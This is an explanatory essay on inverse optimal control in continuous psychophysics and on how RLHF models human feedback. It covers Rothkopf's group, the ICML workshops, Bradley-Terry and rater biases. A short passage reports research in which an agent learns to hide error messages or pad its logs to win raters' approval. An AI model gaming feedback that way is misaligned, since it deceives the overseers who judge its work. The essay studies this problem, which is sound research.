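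In *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* (2022), Straub and Rothkopf reanalyzed these data with four models, each more general than the last. The first was the Kalman filter. The second added variable hand movements and uncertainty about the cursor's position, the third added a penalty for effort, and the fourth added the person's own beliefs about how the blob moves.

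The blob had no momentum, so someone who believes it has a velocity tends to overshoot and then has to correct. Someone who finds movement costly lags behind the blob, and so does someone who sees it poorly. These two causes of lag can be separated because participants tracked blobs at six levels of contrast, and Straub and Rothkopf let perceptual uncertainty vary with contrast while keeping effort cost and hand variability the same. They could attribute lag to vision if it grew as the blob faded, and to effort if it remained when the blob was easy to see.

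The most general model described all three participants best, even after a correction for its extra parameters. Two of the three behaved as if the blob had a velocity. A Kalman filter that assumes people know how the blob moves cannot represent this mistake.

The new model does less well when compared with standard psychophysics. At the five higher contrasts, its estimates of perceptual uncertainty were on average 2.39 times the standard ones, compared with 3.46 times for the Kalman filter. At the lowest contrast, the factors were 4.40 and 5.87. The paper originally gave 1.20 and 1.73 for the higher contrasts. Straub and Rothkopf (2024) explain in *Correction* that their code had multiplied by √2 where it should have divided, which halved the reported factors.

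They write that the mistake didn't qualitatively change their conclusions. The new model is still closer than the Kalman filter, but an estimate that is 20 percent too high might replace the standard test, while one that is more than twice too high can't. The tracking estimates are useful for comparing conditions, since they correlated strongly with the standard ones (above 0.88 for every participant).

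Straub and Rothkopf point out that standard psychophysical tasks often disagree with one another too. They also suggest that people may give up tracking a very faint blob that they can still see. In that case, the cost of effort would vary with contrast, and the model would wrongly count some of the loss of motivation as poor vision.

A later analysis of tracking data from Bonnen's group questions the assumption of near-optimal control. *Inferring Beliefs and Control Parameters from Continuous Behavior* (2026) estimates how strongly people respond to what they see and to what they believe, and it doesn't assume a cost function or optimal behavior. It found that people acted less strongly on their beliefs (a smaller L_t) when the target was harder to see. The standard model doesn't predict this, because its L_t depends on the costs and the dynamics but not on the quality of vision.

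The proposed explanation is that noise in people's mental computations rises with sensory noise. People may still be controlling their movements well, because internal noise can make it sensible to respond more weakly when the target is hard to see. But a method without a cost function can't establish what people want. It can show that someone responds weakly to an error, but not whether they do so to save effort.

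### Eyes and hands

If the model can separate vision from movement, changing only one of them should change only the corresponding estimate. Pisu, Yildiran and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous psychophysics differentiates visual and motor performance across motor domains*, ran an experiment that could test this. Participants tracked a target with a mouse, using either their dominant or their other hand, while special glasses simulated three levels of visual impairment.

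Both changes worsened the match between the target's and the hand's velocity and increased the lag. A doctor therefore can't tell from these two measures alone whether a patient tracks poorly because of their eyes or their hand.

*Benchmarking performance metrics for continuous psychophysics* (2026) reports the same limitation for the Kalman filter's estimate and names inverse optimal control as the way to separate the contributions. *Disentangling visual and motor contributions to continuous psychophysics*, a 2026 preprint on TU Darmstadt's publication list whose authors include Pisu, Straub and Rothkopf, addresses this problem. In *Visual uncertainty about target and cursor in a continuous psychophysics task*, Straub, Maninger and Rothkopf (2024) report that uncertainty about the target and uncertainty about the cursor affect tracking differently, so the visual contribution also has more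 than one part to separate.

### Costs that are not quadratic

The 2021 and 2022 models use quadratic costs, under which missing by two centimeters is four times as bad as missing by one, and overshooting is as bad as undershooting. These costs keep the mathematics manageable, but people may not share them. In *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors*, Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024) allow other costs by modeling the person with a neural network. Given a set of costs, noise levels, prior beliefs and an observation, the network learns to produce the action with the lowest expected cost. Training takes about ten minutes. The researchers can then estimate a participant's costs and beliefs from 60 trials in about ten seconds, because they don't have to solve the decision problem again for each candidate set of costs and beliefs. The method applies to single actions,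 such as a throw, but not to continuous movements, such as tracking.

More flexible cost functions again make it hard to tell what people expect from what they want. A person who throws a bean bag short may expect targets to be close or may want to save effort. In simulations, the researchers could separate these explanations by varying how clearly the person sees the target. Suppose someone expects targets at 2 meters and the real one is at 4. With a clear view they might estimate 3.8 meters, and with a blurred view 3.2, because they rely more on their expectation. A simple quadratic effort cost would instead shorten both throws by the same percentage. Forty-five simulated trials at each of two levels of blur gave more precise estimates than 90 trials at either level alone.

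Straub, Niehues and their co-authors fitted seven cost functions to existing human data on throwing bean bags, sliding pucks and producing a set force. For one participant in the force task, the estimate of what the person expected varied greatly with the choice of cost function. For one in the puck task, the data weren't enough to determine which cost function was best. *People's cost functions in sensorimotor decision-making reveal complex effort costs* (Niehues, Straub and Rothkopf, 2026) later analyzed a wider range of published experiments. In every one, an asymmetrical cost function described behavior better than a quadratic one, and most of these asymmetrical functions included a cost of effort. The quadratic costs in the tracking model may therefore also be too simple, although nobody has shown this for tracking itself.

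### What a navigator knows

The light-dark agent knew the layout of its room and was unsure only of its own position. People are often unsure of the layout too. The commuter who takes the long way through the park may not know about the shortcut. In *What do you know?*, Schultheis, Schönfeld and colleagues (2025) infer what a person knew about the environment from their route. They assume the person is trying to reach a goal in a partly unknown environment, plans optimistically around the gaps in their knowledge, and revises the plan as they discover more. The method produces a posterior over what the person knew, which could show, for example, that they probably turned back because they hadn't known about a dead end. The researchers tested it on simulated routes and on people's routes in an online experiment.

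This approach can mistake a preference for a lack of information, whereas the light-dark baseline did the reverse. If the commuter goes through the park because they like it, an analyst who assumes they only want to get to work will wrongly infer that they don't know the shortcut.

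## The ICML 2024 workshop and the case for cognitive models of human feedback

A company that trains a chatbot on people's ratings has the same problem as the analyst watching the commuter, because a rater who picks a wrong answer may have preferred it or may not have known it was wrong. On 26 July 2024, Rothkopf and six other researchers held a workshop on such problems at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Vienna.

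One of the six was Christos Dimitrakakis, who co-wrote the 2011 papers and is now at the University of Neuchâtel. The others were Thomas Kleine Buening of the Alan Turing Institute, Scott Niekum of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Aadirupa Saha of Apple, Harshit Sikchi of the University of Texas at Austin, and Lirong Xia of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. The speakers were Ariel Procaccia of Harvard, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, Tracy Liu of Tsinghua University, and David Lindner of Google DeepMind.

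The workshop's organizers wrote in the overview on its site (ICML, 2024) that current alignment methods "rely on highly questionable assumptions about the meaning of observed human feedback". Their examples were that people act rationally, that their feedback is unbiased, and that they all give similar feedback and hold similar opinions. In the conference's entry, ICML's *Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment*, the organizers invited perspectives from behavioral psychology, economics and computational social choice, which studies how to combine many people's preferences. In the call for papers, which Sikchi (2024) posted as *CfP*, they also asked for work on bounded rationality and on effort in decision-making.

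This was a joint statement, and Rothkopf appears to have made no public statement on his own about learning from human feedback. The selected publications listed by TU Darmstadt include no solo paper on it either, but they do include a joint 2022 paper on interactive reinforcement learning from several kinds of advice.

The same list includes earlier joint work on language models and morality, mostly with the computer scientists Patrick Schramowski and Kristian Kersting. In 2019 they and Sophie Jentzsch reported human-like moral choices in associations learned from text. *The Moral Choice Machine* followed in 2020, and a 2022 paper reported human-like biases about right and wrong in large pre-trained language models. A 2023 paper, led by Katharina Hämmerl, found that training on several languages affects a model's moral bias. These studies are part of the field's history because they examined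 much older models. They also covered what models learn from text rather than how to interpret a rater's choice.

A second workshop took place in Vancouver on 18 July 2025. Kleine Buening was the only organizer to return, according to ICML's *2nd Workshop on Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment (MoFA)*. The new team kept the 2024 overview, including its criticism of current methods, almost unchanged on the workshop site (ICML, 2025).

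### How RLHF turns comparisons into rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system using a reward function fitted to people's judgements. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on selected prompts and responses. Raters then compare responses to the same prompt, and developers use their choices to train a reward model that scores responses. Finally, developers use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model towards higher-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the first-stage model.

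The second stage needs a *human feedback model*, an assumption about how raters' choices depend on what they want. The usual one, as in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is the Bradley-Terry model. For two responses with rewards r₁ and r₂, the softmax choice model gives

P(1 over 2) = exp(η · r₁) / [exp(η · r₁) + exp(η · r₂)]

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(η · r₁) turns this into

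P(1 over 2) = 1 / [1 + exp(−η · (r₁ − r₂))]

which is the Bradley-Terry model when the inverse temperature η is 1. Fixing η settles the confound between strong preferences and reliable choices by convention. The estimated reward gap is then simply the logarithm of the odds with which raters choose one response over the other.

Suppose raters compare a correct answer with a confident wrong one. They want correct answers, but they spot the error in only 40 percent of comparisons and otherwise pick the wrong answer. The fitted reward for the correct answer minus that for the wrong one is ln(0.4/0.6), or about −0.41, so reinforcement learning will favor the confident error. More ratings of the same kind would only make the estimate of −0.41 more precise.

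A model that includes the detection rate *d* would use

P(correct over wrong) = d / [1 + exp(−gap)]

With *d* = 0.4, the correct answer can win 40 percent of comparisons only if the gap is so large that raters who see the error almost always reject the answer containing it. The Bradley-Terry model errs here in the same way as the baseline in the light-dark task, which treated a need for light as a preference for it.

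The correction depends heavily on *d*, however. If raters spotted 60 percent of errors, the same choices would imply a gap of only 0.69. At 80 percent the gap would be zero, and above that it would be negative. Developers can't determine *d* from the choices alone, so they would have to measure it separately, for example by asking raters to check answers with planted errors.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyzes a similar problem in simple theoretical examples. An agent runs commands on a user's computer, and the raters see only a log of the output. If the raters seldom suspect the agent of hiding error messages, it learns through RLHF to hide them. If they are too skeptical of short logs, it learns to produce long logs that they would rather not read.

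### The argument for cognitive models

The organizers didn't set out a formal argument, but their criticism leads naturally to one:

1. RLHF can infer what people want only by assuming some human feedback model.
2. The usual model treats raters' errors as random, with the same chance of error in any two comparisons that have the same reward gap.
3. Real errors also depend on what raters notice, what they believe and how much effort they make.
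4. If the model leaves these influences out, the fitted rewards will absorb them, however many comparisons there are.
5. Researchers can measure these influences well enough to correct for them.

Developers should therefore build models of perception, belief and effort into RLHF.

The workshop statement supports roughly the first three premises. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, including Niekum, add evidence for the third in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025). Their example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater who thinks the car drives perfectly should prefer the cliff road, while one who expects mistakes should prefer the longer road, even if both want the same thing. In a study, they changed participants' preferences by changing what participants believed about an agent's abilities.

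The fourth premise has mathematical support. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the responses are about equally good from those that are hard because the difference is easy to miss. Bradley-Terry treats both as small reward gaps, so it can rank responses in the wrong order even if most raters choose correctly in every pair. In one of Xing's examples, A is better than B and B is better than C. Under one of the settings Xing considers, about 60 percent of raters choose A over B, 60 percent choose A over C, and 88 percent choose B over C, because the difference between B and C is easy to see. If raters compare each pair 100 times, A wins 120 comparisons and B wins 128. Bradley-Terry ranks responses by total wins when every pair has the same number of comparisons, so it puts B first.

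Xing also looked for such inconsistencies in 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models. Cyclic patterns, which no single set of scores can produce, made up 4.2 percent of the variation in the log odds, compared with 2.5 percent expected from chance. The difference is statistically significant, but it could also have come from pooling different people and prompts, and the loss in predictive accuracy was tiny. However, a good fit doesn't show that the rewards are right. In the illustration above, Bradley-Terry predicts the raters' choices perfectly but gets their preference backwards.

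The fifth premise has the least support. Rothkopf's group has separated perception, effort and goals in tasks such as tracking a blob, where the experimenters control what people see. Comparing two essays involves reading, memory and knowledge of the subject, and nobody has shown that the same methods can separate these.

### Can anyone separate preferences from mistakes?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behavior alone can't reveal both what people want and how they fall short of it. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner that turns rewards into actions. Any behavior fits a person who wants exactly what they do, a person who wants the opposite and always chooses the worst action, and a person who wants nothing and happens to act that way. Watching the person in more situations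 doesn't necessarily help.

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help either, because reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves the behavior unchanged and barely lengthens the description. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the analyst needs "normative assumptions" about rewards or planning, which can't come from observation.

This is a serious limit, but it also applies to Bradley-Terry, which assumes that people want whatever they choose more often. In practice, we have to choose the more believable assumptions. If a developer pays raters for every planted error they find, and the raters find 40 percent, we can reasonably conclude that they missed the rest. This assumes they wanted the money, which few people would dispute. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree on when someone else is being irrational, so people must share some assumptions of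 this kind.

Additional measurements can help with some errors. Xing reanalyzed 31,854 judgements by 25 people about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference, but response times carried some. People took 2.2 seconds on average for ties and 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. But a rater who misses an error may choose the wrong answer quickly, so response times might not reveal the problem in the illustration.

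The reply is also weaker when there is no agreed right answer. Raters who favor long responses may be mistaking length for quality, or they may like detail, and planted errors can't show which.

### The danger of a wrong detailed model

A cognitive model can be wrong too, and a detailed one may then do more damage than a simple one. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) compared two models of people who demonstrate a task to a robot. A literal demonstrator just does the task well, while a pedagogic one chooses actions that teach the robot. Milli and Dragan proved that, under their assumptions, treating a literal demonstrator as pedagogic never works better than treating a pedagogic demonstrator as literal.

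They then used data from 60 participants who moved across a grid with tiles of three colors, each of which was either safe or took away points. Some participants knew that a learner would see their moves and that the learner's score would earn them a bonus. Even for these participants, the robot that assumed teaching was slightly worse at inferring which colors were safe, although the difference was not statistically significant. The teaching model came from recent cognitive science and predicted people's moves fairly well. Letting the robot estimate how much each person was teaching made no difference. Milli and Dragan conclude that a model can get better at predicting behavior without getting better at inferring rewards, and can even get worse at inferring them.

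Simple models aren't automatically safe, however. In the simulations of *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly assuming softmax choice did far more harm than the irrationality itself. One simulated person could plan only a few steps ahead, so they settled for a nearby reward and missed a better one further away. An observer who assumed softmax choice inferred that the distant reward wasn't much better.

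Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how much *misspecification*, a mismatch between the assumed human feedback model and people's actual behavior, harms reward inference. They proved that a tiny mismatch can cause a huge error in the inferred rewards, but the proof relies on a contrived person whose bias affects exactly the actions in the data. Under a condition that rules out such cases, they showed that the expected error in the rewards is at most proportional to the error in the model.

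They also collected demonstrations from 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The players often crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. As the researchers mixed more of the players' real behavior into the assumed model, the inferred rewards steadily improved. That is encouraging, but this procedure moves the model straight toward the truth, while a scientist who adds a plausible but mistaken mechanism might not bring it any closer.

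In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) expect some misspecification to remain in all but perhaps very narrow domains. They therefore derive conditions on how far behavior can depart from each standard model before the inferred rewards become unreliable.

The best response to this objection is to treat the added details as uncertain and test them where the right answer is known. In the illustration, a developer who doesn't know the detection rate should consider a range of rates. If that range includes values on both sides of 80 percent, the developer can't yet say which answer raters prefer. Assuming a rate of 40 percent without measuring it could be as bad as ignoring detection, because the correction would override raters' real preference if they noticed every error and still preferred the confident answer.

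### Learning the human model from data

Developers might avoid hand-built psychological models by training a large model on human choices. Joshua Peterson and colleagues tried this for gambling decisions with choices13k, a dataset covering more than 13,000 pairs of gambles. Their most flexible neural network predicted people's choices best. *Computational Scientific Discovery in Psychology* describes the outcome as a new theory of risky choice discovered by machine learning.

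Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, tested how well such networks carry over from one dataset to another. The team included Rothkopf. They compared choices13k, which came from 14,711 online workers, with CPC15, which came from 446 participants in laboratory experiments in Israel. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. (Because CPC15 has only 150 problems, they first trained its network on artificial choices from a psychological model.)

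The laboratory-trained network's predictions of the share of people who would choose each gamble were typically off by about 7 percentage points on new laboratory problems, but by about 17 points on the online data. A network trained only on the online data was off by about 11 points on new online problems and 14 on the laboratory test problems. Training on the much larger online dataset should have helped with the laboratory problems, so the researchers concluded that the two groups of participants had behaved differently.

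The difference was clearest when one gamble was plainly better, with at least as good a chance of reaching any given payoff. For 95 percent of such problems in the laboratory data, between 84 and 100 percent of choices went to the better gamble. The corresponding range online was 62 to 97 percent. Thomas and colleagues suspected that the online workers' decisions were noisier, so they added two kinds of noise to the laboratory-trained network:

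P(online) = 0.276 × 0.5 + 0.724 × softened P(laboratory)

The first term represents the 27.6 percent of participants who are guessing. The second represents everyone else and multiplies the log odds of their choices by 0.62, which moves them toward even odds. If the laboratory network predicts that 95 percent of people will choose a gamble, the combined model predicts 76 percent. These two adjustments reduced the typical error on new online problems from about 17 to 12 percentage points and closed more than half the gap between the networks.

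The 27.6 percent figure is an estimate from the model. The datasets contained only the proportion of people who made each choice, so the researchers couldn't check whether particular workers were guessing. They also warn against treating laboratory data as a gold standard, since laboratory participants often fail attention checks too.

This study gives good reason not to treat a network's accuracy on one large dataset as proof of a general theory of choice. A network trained on raters' choices would likewise learn both their preferences and their guessing. But the adjustment that worked was very simple. Multiplying the log odds by 0.62 amounts to lowering the inverse temperature, and guessing only pulls choices further toward 50 percent. Neither effect can make people choose their less preferred option more than half the time, as they do in the illustration. The study therefore supports combining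 large models with psychological theory, but it doesn't show that developers need detailed models of perception.

A bigger or more varied dataset might also solve the transfer problem without any theory. But it wouldn't solve the problem in the illustration, because perfectly predicting that raters will choose the wrong answer 60 percent of the time doesn't reveal whether they want that answer.

### Trials with language models

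The most direct recent test replaces the fixed inverse temperature with a different one for each comparison. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, had a language model act as a judge and estimate the probability *D* that a rater's choice reflected a cognitive bias, such as the sunk cost fallacy. They then set

η = 1 / [1 + exp(−k · (θ − D))]

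where θ is the level of suspicion at which a choice starts to lose much of its influence and *k* sets how abruptly this happens. A choice that looks biased gets an η near 0 and barely affects the reward model.

The researchers used questions designed to provoke biases and simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. Before training on this feedback, the language model Mistral-7B answered 42.4 percent of the test questions in the larger of two datasets correctly. Ordinary RLHF with a fixed η cut this to 1.8 percent, while the new method raised it to 67.6 percent. When the raters chose biased and correct answers equally often, the scores were 47.9 percent for ordinary RLHF and 82.7 percent for the new method. The method also improved a second language model and did not significantly lower performance on a separate test of truthfulness.

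The gains depended on how accurately the judge detected each type of bias. For the 21 types it detected with more than 85 percent accuracy, the new method beat ordinary RLHF by over 80 percentage points. For the four types it detected with less than 55 percent accuracy, the improvement was at most one point. On the smaller dataset, which had only 21 test questions, the improvement over the untrained model was not statistically significant.

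When three choices favor the biased answer and one favors the correct answer, the correct answer gets the higher reward only if the judge gives each biased choice less than a third of the correct one's weight. The judge therefore more or less has to identify the biased answer. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism in letting a language model overrule what people say they prefer. Because the raters were simulated, the experiment can't show how often the judge would mistake a real person's unusual preference for a bias.

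Other researchers have tried to estimate raters' reliability from the rating process. Horter and colleagues describe a 2024 workshop paper by Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan that adjusts the inverse temperature using signs of difficulty such as clicks and time spent. The paper didn't test whether this reduces cognitive bias. Horter and colleagues object that judging reliability only by a question's difficulty also discounts raters who got a difficult question right.

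Differences between raters were a larger theme at the 2025 workshop. The program included *LoRe*, a method for personalizing language models through their reward models, and a dataset called Community Alignment. This work addresses the problem of pooling data from people with different goals, which Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf addressed with a hierarchical model in 2011. But personalization alone wouldn't correct the confident error. If every rater misses the same mistakes, each rater's reward function will contain the same false preference.
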